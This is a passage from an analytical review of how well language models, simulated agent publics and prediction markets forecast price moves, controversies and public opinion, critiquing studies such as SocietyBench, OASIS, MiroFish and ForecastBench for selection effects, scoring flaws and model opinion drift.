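One likely reason is that it predicts too many moves. About 75% of the price changes in the training data had no credited article, but Yu and colleagues dropped enough of these to train the attributor on a roughly even mix of changes with and without one. In the test data, the hindsight model found a news cause for only 19% of changes on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket. An attributor trained on an even mix will tend to put too little weight on "no event". If this is the problem, rescaling the weights to match the real frequencies might fix much of it.

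The direction scores also penalize forecasts of no change. Yu and colleagues leave out cases in which the price did not move, so repeating the last price scores 0%. A forecaster who predicts a move in 40 cases out of 100 and gets 30 of them right scores 30%, while someone tossing a coin every time scores about 50%. GPT-5.5's predicted moves on Polymarket were positively correlated with the real ones, so its score of 33.7% probably reflects many answers that repeated the last price. The Social World Model adds up many small numbers, so it almost always predicts some move.

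PatchTST had the best direction score on Polymarket, although its input included no news. It may have learned to predict reversals, since 42% of large price moves on Polymarket reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi.

The test days were also unusually eventful. On most days a contract's price hardly moves, and copying the last price would nearly always give the best forecast, so Yu and colleagues discarded many of these days. That makes sense for studying reactions to news, but someone using the system would not know in advance which days to skip. Any predicted move is an error on a day when the price stays flat, so a system that predicts moves would probably have a worse MASE if all days were included.

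The system also doesn't have to foresee the news, because its three-day search window runs up to the target price and can include articles published after the last price the model receives. Yu and colleagues chose this task because they think reactions are easier to predict than events. But an article published after that last price may describe a move that traders have already made, such as a report that bitcoin fell that afternoon. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of AI agents trading stocks, includes a stricter test that cuts off information before a company's announcement and deducts trading costs. The study reports that the agents' only advantage came from what they had memorised in training.

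### Cases with an identified news cause

The Social World Model's best results come from the cases in which the hindsight model credited at least one article with the move.

| Cases with a credited article | MASE, Polymarket | MASE, Kalshi | Right direction, Polymarket | Right direction, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 1.008 | 1.232 | 51.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.895 | 1.004 | 53.4% | 71.1% |
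| Social World Model | 0.933 | 0.800 | 68.5% | 84.5% |
| Social World Model with hindsight weights | 0.892 | 0.738 | 84.4% | 89.4% |

But a model that could see the outcome chose these cases. Its prompt tells it to score an article 0 if the news should have pushed the price the other way. Suppose 100 contracts each have one relevant article, and the price follows the article 50 times and goes against it 50 times. The news is then useless for predicting direction. But the model would exclude the 50 cases in which the price went against the article, and a forecaster who followed the tone of the news would be right in all 50 that remained.

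The real selection is less extreme, because most contracts have several articles and the hindsight model makes mistakes. Still, nobody could pick out these cases until the price had moved, so the 84.5% does not mean that someone who sees important news about a Kalshi contract can predict the direction of the price 84.5% of the time.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more informative because both models were tested on the same cases, but it isn't quite fair. The Social World Model was trained on labels from the same hindsight model that selected the cases, so its training included examples of which news that model labels as relevant. GPT-5.5 also loses points whenever it repeats the last price. The Kalshi figures come from only about 140 cases, so the gap between the two models is about 19 cases, some of which may be contracts on the same event.

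The Kalshi MASE of 0.800 against 1.004 is harder to dismiss, because repeating the last price carries no special penalty there. It suggests that training helped a small model turn news into price forecasts on that exchange. On Polymarket, however, GPT-5.5 had the lower MASE.

Choosing the cases by a rule that ignores the outcome would remove the problem. Researchers could keep every contract for which the attributor gives "no event" a weight below one half, or every contract with an official announcement due that day. They would need to report different kinds of event separately. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) found that, one day before the news, Polymarket prices correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in its sample but only 56% of geopolitical events. Prices already reflect much of a central bank's news before the announcement, so there may be little movement left to forecast.

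### Finding the event that matters

For the results labeled "posterior", Yu and colleagues replaced the attributor's weights with the hindsight model's. This version can't be used to forecast, because its weights depend on the outcome. They present it as an upper bound on what better attribution could achieve. Because it outperformed the ordinary system, they conclude that the main bottleneck is identifying the right event in a noisy news cycle.

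Much of the gain seems to come from identifying when nothing in the news matters. With hindsight weights, the system predicts no change in most cases. This is why its direction scores over all cases are so low, even though its MASE is the best. The attributor was already fairly good at ranking the news. Its top three events included the hindsight model's top event in 88% of Kalshi cases and 85% of Polymarket cases.

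But the hindsight weights reflect the direction of the price move as well as which event mattered, because an article that points the wrong way gets a score of 0. Someone who knew which story traders would care about, but not which way they would react, would do worse than this row suggests.

Even with these hints, the system is poor at predicting the size of a move. In the Kalshi cases with a credited article, prices moved by 10.4 points on average, and the forecasts with hindsight weights missed by 7.7 points. On Polymarket, GPT-5.5 without hindsight weights had almost the same MASE as the system had with them, and its predicted moves correlated slightly more closely with the real ones (0.48 against 0.44). The "posterior" row is therefore a limit only on this system, not on forecasting in general.

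The labels are also uncertain. Qwen3.5-397B found a news cause for 11.9% of price changes, while the smaller Qwen3-32B found one for 47.8%. No independent record shows which is closer to the truth. Some attributions look sensible and others do not. When the price of a contract on a Japanese interest-rate rise went from 69 to 84 cents, the hindsight model attributed the change to an earlier report that the Bank of Japan would consider the pros and cons of a rise. But when a contract on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum fell from 32 to 22.5 cents, the model gave a causal score of 0.75 to an article saying that Ethereum was trading flat. It often attributed moves in other Ethereum contracts to the same article, whether their prices rose or fell.

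*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) uses the term "narrative bias" for this tendency of language models to produce coherent causal stories that the evidence does not justify. Researchers could measure it here by mixing in articles from a different month and counting how often the hindsight model attributes the price move to one of them.

Later prices are another way to check the labels. Stock-market studies cited in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* found that prices tend to continue in the same direction after a move with news and reverse after a move without news. If the labels are right, moves credited to news should last longer than uncredited ones. The fall in the Ethereum contract soon reversed. Kalshi had more credited moves and fewer reversals than Polymarket, which fits the pattern, but two exchanges are too few to establish it.

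### Hypothetical news

The Social World Model can also estimate the effect of hypothetical news. To do this, Yu and colleagues skip the attributor and give the second model an invented article. An article reporting a 30% crash in oil prices lowered the predicted chance of the Japanese rate rise by 16 points, which is plausible because cheaper oil reduces inflation. Another, reporting record corporate profits from a weak yen, lowered it by 13 points. Yu and colleagues consider this an error because a weak currency makes imports more expensive, which puts pressure on the bank to raise rates.

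A forecast about an invented event can't be scored, because there is no outcome to compare it with. The answers may also be exaggerated, because the second model learns only from articles that were credited with a move. Suppose a certain kind of story raises the price by 10 points half the time and has no effect otherwise. The hindsight model credits the story when it has an effect and "no event" when it doesn't, so the second model learns an effect of 10 points. In an ordinary forecast, the attributor can correct this by giving the story a weight of 0.5. Without the attributor, the answer stays at 10 points, although the average effect is 5.

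### Whether a price measures public belief

Yu and colleagues treat prices as a better measure of public opinion than surveys or social media, which they consider unrepresentative. They argue that markets have a broad base of participants who think carefully because they have money at stake, and that questions attract trading only while the answer is uncertain. They also cite theoretical work showing that a price can approximate the average belief of traders.

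That last point has been in dispute for two decades. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, imagined traders who spend their whole budget on whichever side of a contract they think is underpriced. Suppose 100 traders have $1 each and "yes" contracts cost 75 cents, so "no" contracts cost 25 cents. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", so the market balances when 75 traders buy 100 "yes" contracts and the other 25 buy 100 "no" contracts. The price then shows only that 75% of traders think the chance is above 75%. If the "yes" buyers believe it is barely above 75% and the "no" buyers believe it is near zero, the average belief is about 56%. If the "yes" buyers are nearly certain and the "no" buyers believe it is just below 75%, the average is about 94%.

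Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders dislike risk and bet more when the price is further from what they believe. In models with such traders, the price is usually close to the average belief, typically within a percentage point when opinions are not too spread out. Yu and colleagues rely on this work, which supports reading the price as an average of traders' beliefs that gives wealthier traders more weight.

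Even a perfect average of everyone's probability estimates would differ from a poll of who people expect to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 vote, while about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than his opponent. Both figures can be right, because someone who gives Bush a 51% chance counts fully towards the 62%.

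Prediction-market traders are also unrepresentative of the public. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) found that 1% of the 3.1 million Polymarket accounts it examined were responsible for 79.2% of trading. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) studied Kalshi's 2024 election traders, of whom 86% were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once, the ones most likely to be expressing a preference, put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 5,000 trades, and were responsible for 79% of the volume, put 64% of their money in the main contracts on Donald Trump.

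Market prices made Trump the favourite and were more accurate than the poll-based forecasts. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to active traders who bet on what they expect rather than what they want. Betting this way helps the price forecast the winner but makes it a poor measure of sympathy. If a scandal makes people pity a minister but convinces traders that resignation is certain, the price of the resignation contract rises. A contract on the minister's next approval rating would come closer to measuring sympathy, though its price would still be the traders' guess about a poll.

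Prices can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 30 days and is equally likely on each day until it happens. After one quiet day, the chance of it happening before the deadline falls to 29.2%. The system's "no event" forecast of no change is therefore slightly too high on every such day. A forecaster who always predicted a small fall would usually get the direction right.

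Trading itself also moves prices. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) placed random trades, which carried no information, in 817 markets. Their effects on prices were still visible 60 days later, although they had faded somewhat, and busier markets were harder to move. *Prediction Markets?*, a study of more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign, found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges. The public has only one average belief about a question at any moment, so at least part of that difference must come from the exchanges and their traders.

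Some of these price moves may also influence news coverage. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) identified 44,976 moves of at least five points that came with a burst of one-sided trading. In the days after such a move, journalists quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. Ibrahim and Zaki caution that the same outside event could have caused both the trading and the coverage. But if a large trade does lead journalists to quote the price, the resulting article can appear among the Social World Model's candidate causes for the next day's move.

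## How controversies unfold: SocietyBench and simulated societies

A prediction-market price covers one question, but a public controversy can change direction several times in a few weeks. An accusation might lead to a denial, an inquiry, and then a second wave of anger at the inquiry's findings. Researchers have tried two ways of forecasting such a sequence with language models. One is to show a model how the controversy began and ask what happens next, as in *SocietyBench*, an August 2026 benchmark that uses disguised past events. The other is to simulate a small public, let its members argue, and see where their opinions end up.

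### Five disguised events

*SocietyBench* covers a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American attempt to force a sale of TikTok or ban it, the computer maker Super Micro's struggle to stay listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. For each event, software gathered web news and posts from five social-media platforms and condensed them into a dated timeline, with facts and public opinion in separate layers. At each of 25 cutoff dates per event, a model reads the timeline up to that date and answers questions about what happened next. For some questions, it estimates how likely something is to happen within a certain period. For others, it predicts the date on which something will happen.

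To keep the models from remembering these stories, the researchers replaced every name and moved all the dates in a story by the same number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three language models then tried to identify the real event, and the researchers revised the story until none of them could.

Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on the yes-or-no questions by only 1 point on average. The researchers infer that the models weren't relying on memory. But the scores would also barely change if the models had already partly recognised the disguised stories. Some events are hard to disguise, such as a president raising tariffs on dozens of countries at once.

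### Two scores and what 50 means

For the yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Questions about the distant future or very short windows count for less. Answering 50% every time scores 50.

The researchers call this a calibration score, but it rewards exaggeration. Suppose that 70% of events of a certain kind happen. A forecaster who says 70% each time misses by 30 points in seven cases out of ten and by 70 points in the other three. The average miss is 42 points, which gives a score of 58. A forecaster who says 100% each time misses by 30 points on average and scores 70. The Brier score would favour the first forecaster. When the researchers rescored the answers with it, the models stayed in the same order, so this flaw doesn't explain which model won.

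For dates, the researchers divide the 90 days after each cutoff into three 30-day periods. If a model's guess is four days off for an event near the middle of a period, it loses 8/30 of the points and scores 73. The researchers say that always guessing the middle of the right period would score about 50, but their formula gives a higher average, 62.5 if events fall evenly across the period. The formula ignores any part of a miss that extends beyond the period, so such a guess never scores below 50.

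| Model | Whether | When | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

Every model beat two simple rules at predicting whether events would happen. One rule assumed that each kind of event would continue as often as it had so far in the story, and scored 53.8. The other used only the last seven days and scored 54.2. The evidence that models can predict when events would happen is weaker. The bottom three models scored about the same as guessing the middle of the period would, although that guess has the advantage of knowing which period is right.

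The models scored higher on events that never happened (76.1 on average) than on events that did (60.3). This means they gave false events an average probability of about 24% and real ones about 60%. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned furthest towards "no", giving false events 16% and real ones 46%. The correct answer was "yes" for about half the questions. In ordinary life, most things that someone might ask about don't happen, so leaning towards "no" would cause less error. It is still a serious fault in forecasting sudden turns, because those are the events the models miss.

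The hardest questions covered the same event over windows that grew from 7 to 90 days. Without them, the average calibration score would have been 7.2 points higher. The researchers attribute this to the models predicting that a hot story would stay hot over the next few days. Unlike the persistence baseline, the models predicted further developments, much as the Social World Model predicted too many price moves. This explanation is plausible, and the seven-day rule's poor score supports it. But the questions may also have been hard because a seven-day window requires more precise timing than a 90-day one.

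### Events more than opinions

The overall score of 75.0 is little evidence of how well models forecast public sympathy. *SocietyBench* has 25,364 yes-or-no questions, but it does not report how many concern opinion or how well the models did on those. Anyone could count the opinion questions in the public question banks, but scoring the models on them would mean running the models again, because their individual answers are not public. The opinion layer comes from social-media posts, so even a perfect score on it would only show that a model can forecast sentiment among people who post.

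The Wuhan library dispute is the event most like an ordinary public controversy, and the models were worst at timing it. Their average timing score was 59.1, the lowest for any of the five events, and GPT-5.5's was 55.6, the lowest of the six models. GPT-5.5 scored above 84 on TikTok and Super Micro. Public outrage isn't announced in advance, as court and stock exchange deadlines often are. One dispute can't establish that controversies are harder to time, but it is a reason not to apply the average across events to them.

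Five events is also a small sample, however many questions the researchers ask about each. If a conflict ends unexpectedly, hundreds of answers can be wrong at once. GPT-5.5 still leads when any one event is removed, though its lead can shrink to 2.4 points. On timing, it beat Kimi K2.5 by 21.4 points for the tariffs but trailed it on the Wuhan dispute. A study of a single event could therefore have reported a very different gap between the two models, depending on the event.

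### Building an artificial public

An agent simulation is meant to reproduce how a controversy unfolds by having agents react to one another's posts, instead of predicting the next step directly. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used system that simulates X or Reddit with up to a million agents.

The researcher first gives each agent a persona, which is either based on a real user's name, self-description and old posts or invented by a language model. The researcher then sets up a network of who follows whom. Each agent also has 24 probabilities of being online, one for each hour of the day. The system uses these to choose which agents are active in each step, which represents three minutes.

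A feed then determines what each active agent sees. In the imitation of X, it mixes popular posts by accounts the agent follows with posts by strangers that match the agent's interests. In the imitation of Reddit, it ranks posts by a published formula, under which a post needs ten times as many net upvotes to rank level with one posted 12.5 hours later.

The language model reads these posts in the role of the agent, writes out its reasoning, and picks one of up to 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, following someone or doing nothing. The system records the action in a database, which changes what other agents see in the next step. After many steps, the researcher measures the overall result by counting reposts or giving all the agents a questionnaire.

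In principle, simulation could reveal things that a direct question would miss. A model may be able to predict how each kind of person would react to a rumour, but not what happens when thousands of them react to one another. Simulation can work this out, but it takes a lot of computing. Yang and colleagues' run with a million agents took up to a week on 24 specialised AI chips to cover 60 steps, or three hours of simulated time.

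To compare OASIS with reality, Yang and colleagues reconstructed 198 cascades from two collections of Twitter rumours. They gave the agents the real users' profiles, earlier posts, activity patterns and follow relationships, then released the original post. The simulated cascades were off by about 30% on average in how many people they reached, how broad they became and how long their chains of reposts were, and the chains were too short. The 30% error is hard to judge without the score of a simple forecast, such as the average curve of the other cascades.

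A second test repeated an experiment on herding, in which researchers gave some new comments one like or one dislike before anyone else saw them. An initial like affected agents and people similarly. After an initial dislike, people tended to correct it with likes, whereas agents added more dislikes. Small early differences can grow large, as they did in Music Lab, so if agents follow early dislikes more readily than people do, a simulation can wrongly predict that a post will become unpopular when real readers would have corrected the early dislikes.

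The number of agents can also change the result. When Yang and colleagues showed agents false statements, an early dislike had no effect among 100 agents but a clear effect among 10,000. A small simulation run to save money may therefore give a different answer from a large one.

### MiroFish against its own model

MiroFish is free software that turns OASIS into a forecasting service. The user uploads documents, such as news reports or a draft policy, and types in a question. The software extracts the people and organisations involved and their relationships, generates personas from them, and runs the personas on two simulated platforms at once. A separate agent then writes a report, and the user can question any of the personas. The project's slogan is "Predicting Anything", and the project promises to let decision-makers test policies and public relations "at zero risk".

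*SocietyBench* directly tested whether simulation helps by running MiroFish on Doubao and also asking Doubao the same questions without a simulation. MiroFish scored 63.1 and Doubao alone scored 63.4. A gap of 0.3 points on five events is too small to show that the simulation did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. It did not help on the Wuhan dispute either, even though MiroFish's own demonstration video is about a controversy at Wuhan University. Two other ways of organising agents did slightly worse, with planning before answering lowering the score by 1.3 points and debate lowering it by 2.9.

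The likely reason is that MiroFish had no information that Doubao lacked. Yang and colleagues' reconstructions used a real follower network, which showed who could reach whom. MiroFish generates its public from the same text that can be given to Doubao directly, and Doubao also plays every character. The simulated discussion can therefore rearrange Doubao's existing assumptions, but it can't add facts about the actual public.

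A much smaller trial gave a similar result. In WPP's *MiroFish*, a data scientist at the advertising group asked the software whether the American stock market would rise or fall on one day in May 2026. It gave the same forecast as a similar model asked a single question, and both were wrong. One day is too little to judge accuracy, but the trial showed that users can't choose the number of agents. MiroFish bases it on the number of names in the uploaded text, and the tester, who wanted 100 agents, got about 25.

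These tests don't rule out simulation as a forecasting method. Every system in *SocietyBench* answered each question once, but the natural way to use a simulation is to run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. A simulation with a real network might also do better. But a developer who claims that simulated crowds improve forecasts should be able to show that the crowds forecast better than the underlying model alone.

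### Older equations for changing minds

Sociologists and mathematicians simulated opinion long before language models existed, with equations in place of characters. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions around them, and under mild conditions everyone ends up agreeing. Real societies don't, so the Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) explains it as a difference between an innate opinion, which a person would hold without any outside influence and which never changes, and an expressed opinion, which does. In each round,

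new opinion = *s* × (average opinion of the person's contacts) + (1 − *s*) × (the person's innate opinion)

where *s* is the person's openness to influence, from 0 to 1.

Suppose Ann's support for a minister is 80 out of 100, and Ben's is 20. Ann's openness is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.25. In the first round, Ann moves to 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 50, and Ben moves to 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Average |
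|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 57.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 41.6 |
| In the long run | 54.3 | 28.6 | 41.4 |

They never agree, and the average falls by almost nine points because Ben is more stubborn. A pollster might look for an event that caused the drop, but no news about the minister has come out.

The model also can't move anyone's opinion outside the range in which the group began, because every new opinion is an average of existing ones, as *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) explains. If everyone starts between 20 and 80, talk alone can't take anyone to 90. To represent a scandal that turns even the minister's friends against him, the modeller has to add the effect of the news separately, which requires already knowing roughly how large it is.

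### Agents drift towards the model's own opinion

Language-model agents don't reliably follow these equations, and the way they depart from them is a problem for forecasting. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, then tested which equations best predicted the agents' opinions in new discussions. Accounting for stubbornness or a tendency to listen to like-minded agents barely improved the predictions. Adding a constant pull on all the agents towards the same opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, helped most. It reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

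This pull is clearest for Meta's Llama 3.1 on gun control. About 67% of an agent's next opinion came from its previous one, 4% from its initial opinion, and less than 1% from the other agents. The remaining 29% was a pull towards 0.85, on a scale from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. By this equation, an agent that starts at −1 moves to about −0.46, then −0.10, then 0.14, changing sides in three steps with almost no influence from the other agents. An observer who saw only the posts might think the discussion had persuaded it.

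Probine and colleagues caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts or the way they measured opinions. The topic also seems to matter. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents discussed an invented person called Noah, about whom a model should have no view. These agents were very open to one another, with an average *s* between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on the model. Simulated discussion may therefore work best on subjects about which the language model has no opinion, but such subjects rarely divide the public.

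The choice of model can determine whether a simulated public reaches agreement. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran the same discussion of electric-car subsidies with six models. In each run, ten agents talked for 20 rounds and filled in the same questionnaire after each round. The standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, began at 0.47. It fell to 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is close to consensus, but only to 0.36 with Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked in much the same order on a second subject, the four-day week, so the differences probably weren't due to chance.

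Two small models differed even more in Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*. A hundred agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. When half began by strongly agreeing that it is and half by strongly disagreeing, Llama agents in most networks drifted towards agreeing, while Gemma agents barely changed their opinions over 100 rounds. Telling each agent what its neighbours thought made some Gemma groups shift. It also led most Llama groups to agree, even when 90 of the 100 agents had begun by strongly disagreeing. Llama's tendency to agree with positive statements is a more likely cause than persuasion by the minority, although real minorities of 10% occasionally win over everyone else.

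Realistic starting data doesn't remove the problem. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) based its agents on real Twitter users from the time of Italy's 2022 election. The agents wrote coherent posts and formed a realistic network, but their posts varied less in tone and toxicity than the real conversations did. Changing the simulation's settings made no significant difference to the results. If changing the network or feed has no effect, the simulation can't be used to predict what a different network or feed would do.

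### Fitting the past or predicting the unseen

A simulation may match a real controversy because it predicted the events or because its designers adjusted it until it matched. Pokharel and Dantu's experiment shows that a close fit to known data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. They had groups of three agents discuss medical diagnoses and fitted an equation that gave each agent a hidden belief. On the discussions used for fitting, the equation explained between 61% and 86% of the variation in how opinions moved, far more than the classical models did. On new discussions, it explained 44% for Llama 3.1 but only 8% for Alibaba's Qwen3, slightly less than the classical models did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, it did worse than always predicting the average movement.

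*SocialFiVis* (2026) is a clear case of fitting. It simulates two online finance communities, using the activity, sentiment and topic concentration observed in the real ones as inputs. It then compares the output with the record of the same communities and reports strong agreement in the trends. The paper calls this standard practice, and it is reasonable for studying how a community works, but a forecaster would not have next month's sentiment to use as an input.

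Yang and colleagues' simulations of 198 cascades come closer to prediction, because the agents had to spread the post themselves. But the cascades were about eight years old, and the researchers knew which users had taken part in each one. A large part of forecasting a cascade that hasn't happened yet is working out who might join in.

The best comparison with real shifts in opinion comes from an earlier system, HiSim. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports HiSim's results and builds on them. HiSim simulated 1,000 real Twitter users in each of three American movements: MeToo, Black Lives Matter, and the dispute over the abortion ruling *Roe v. Wade*. A language model played the 300 most influential users, and simple equations governed the other 700. The researchers chose the equations' settings using about one week of each movement, then tested the simulation on another week.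 They scored it by the correlation between simulated and real average attitudes over 14 half-day steps.

| Movement | Best equations alone | With a language model, Lorenz equations | With a language model, relative-agreement equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Adding the language model improved the correlation in all 15 combinations of movement and equations, on a week not used for tuning. However, a forecaster would have had to choose the equations in advance, and the version that did best on two movements did badly on the third. The Lorenz version is a fairer choice because it beat the best result from equations alone on all three movements, though only narrowly on *Roe*.

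The researchers fed real news into the simulation as it ran. In the *Roe* simulation, for example, a report of arrests at protests arrived at step 11. The test therefore measured how the simulated public reacted to news, much like the Social World Model's price forecasts, and not whether the simulation could forecast the week as a whole. The movements were also famous and already over, so the language model's training data may have included how they went.

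Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a shift. If real support falls from 50% to 40% and simulated support falls from 50% to 49% along a curve of the same shape, the correlation is 1. A comparison with a forecast of no change would have revealed such an error, but the results compare the simulation only with the equations.

HiSim also shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of predictions about individual users. The language model correctly predicted the stance of 96.8% of the MeToo users' responses. But its F1 score, which weights support, neutrality and opposition equally if computed in the usual way, was only 0.34. If 96.8% of the responses were supportive, labelling all of them as supportive would give an F1 score of about 0.33. The model seems to have predicted the majority's stance correctly but rarely identified who would dissent.

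Several other projects compare simulations with real trends. Pokharel and Dantu report that their model, OpinioNet, outperformed the Friedkin–Johnsen model and two other classical models on real social-media data. OpinioNet also takes account of outside events, which the classical models leave out, so part of its advantage may come from that extra information. *SocietyBench* describes two more projects, SocioVerse and MF-LLM, as steps towards testing predictions, but notes that they check whether a whole simulated population follows the real trend, not whether anyone could forecast a particular event. Zhang and colleagues have since used simulated households to estimate consumer confidence for months after their language model's training cutoff, so the model could not have remembered the results. But they were estimating the current state of a regular survey, not forecasting how a new controversy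 will unfold.

### Simulation as exploration

Many researchers who build simulations don't claim to predict the future. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a simulation reproduces known behaviour and exploring what would follow from conditions that nobody has observed. Real experiments on whole societies are expensive, impossible to repeat exactly and sometimes unethical. In a simulation, a researcher can stop at any step, make two copies, give one a different policy or news report, and compare what follows.

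This argument is stronger than it may seem, because an error that affects both copies equally cancels out when the two are compared. Drift towards a language model's own opinion might be one such error.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran their agents both with and without discussion, so their results can be used to test this hope by isolating the effect of discussion. The table gives the final spread of opinions. For GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5, the figure without discussion is calculated from the difference the researchers report.

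| Model | Without discussion | With discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | +0.09 |

The errors don't cancel out. A researcher studying whether discussion brings people together would conclude from GPT-4.1 that it does, from Claude Opus 5 that it makes almost no difference, and from Claude Sonnet 5 that it drives them slightly apart. Each answer might look convincing on its own, but the simulations don't show which, if any, is true of people. Dividing the agents into labelled groups also had inconsistent effects. It pushed GPT-4.1's agents further apart than they had begun, but not those of the other five models.

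Exploration can still help find possibilities that nobody had considered. If one simulated public out of fifty turns against a charity because of a remark in its press release, the charity can reread the press release and judge for itself whether the reaction makes sense. It doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 2% or 20%. But someone who chooses the policy that did best in a simulation is using the simulation as a forecast, whatever its designers call it. MiroFish encourages this use by offering to test policies "at zero risk".

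Researchers can also test whether a simulation produces the right range of outcomes. They could run it 100 times on each of several dozen new controversies and check how often the real outcome falls within the range of the middle 80 runs. For a well-calibrated simulation, it would do so about 80% of the time. To be useful, that range would also have to be narrower than one based on similar past controversies, since a wide enough range would include any outcome. Another test is to simulate the Music Lab market and check whether different runs produce different hits, since luck helped determine which songs became hits in the real experiment.

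## Models against prediction markets and human forecasters

So far, simulating a crowd has not been shown to forecast better than asking a model directly. Direct questions also allow much larger tests, because anyone can put the same question to a model, a professional forecaster and a prediction market and compare their accuracy. Most of these questions concern wars, prices, elections and sport. Good scores on them make it more plausible that models can forecast attention and opinion, but don't establish it.

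### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench is a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market" questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, many of them about one-off events.

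The Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts. Thirty-nine of them answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered only later sets, so the benchmark has to adjust scores for question difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error, so a score below zero means the forecaster was more accurate than the market price. If the price was 70% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05.

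In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best models 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters and projected that they would catch up around November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that they had probably caught up already. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, since a noisy test can miss a real gap.

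On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute is comparing AI systems, which keep improving, with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

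Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus give people and bots the same questions at about the same time. In *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), Metaculus compared a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. If the professionals had given the actual outcome an 80% chance, those scores would mean the bots had given it about 65% and 79%.

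*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in spring.

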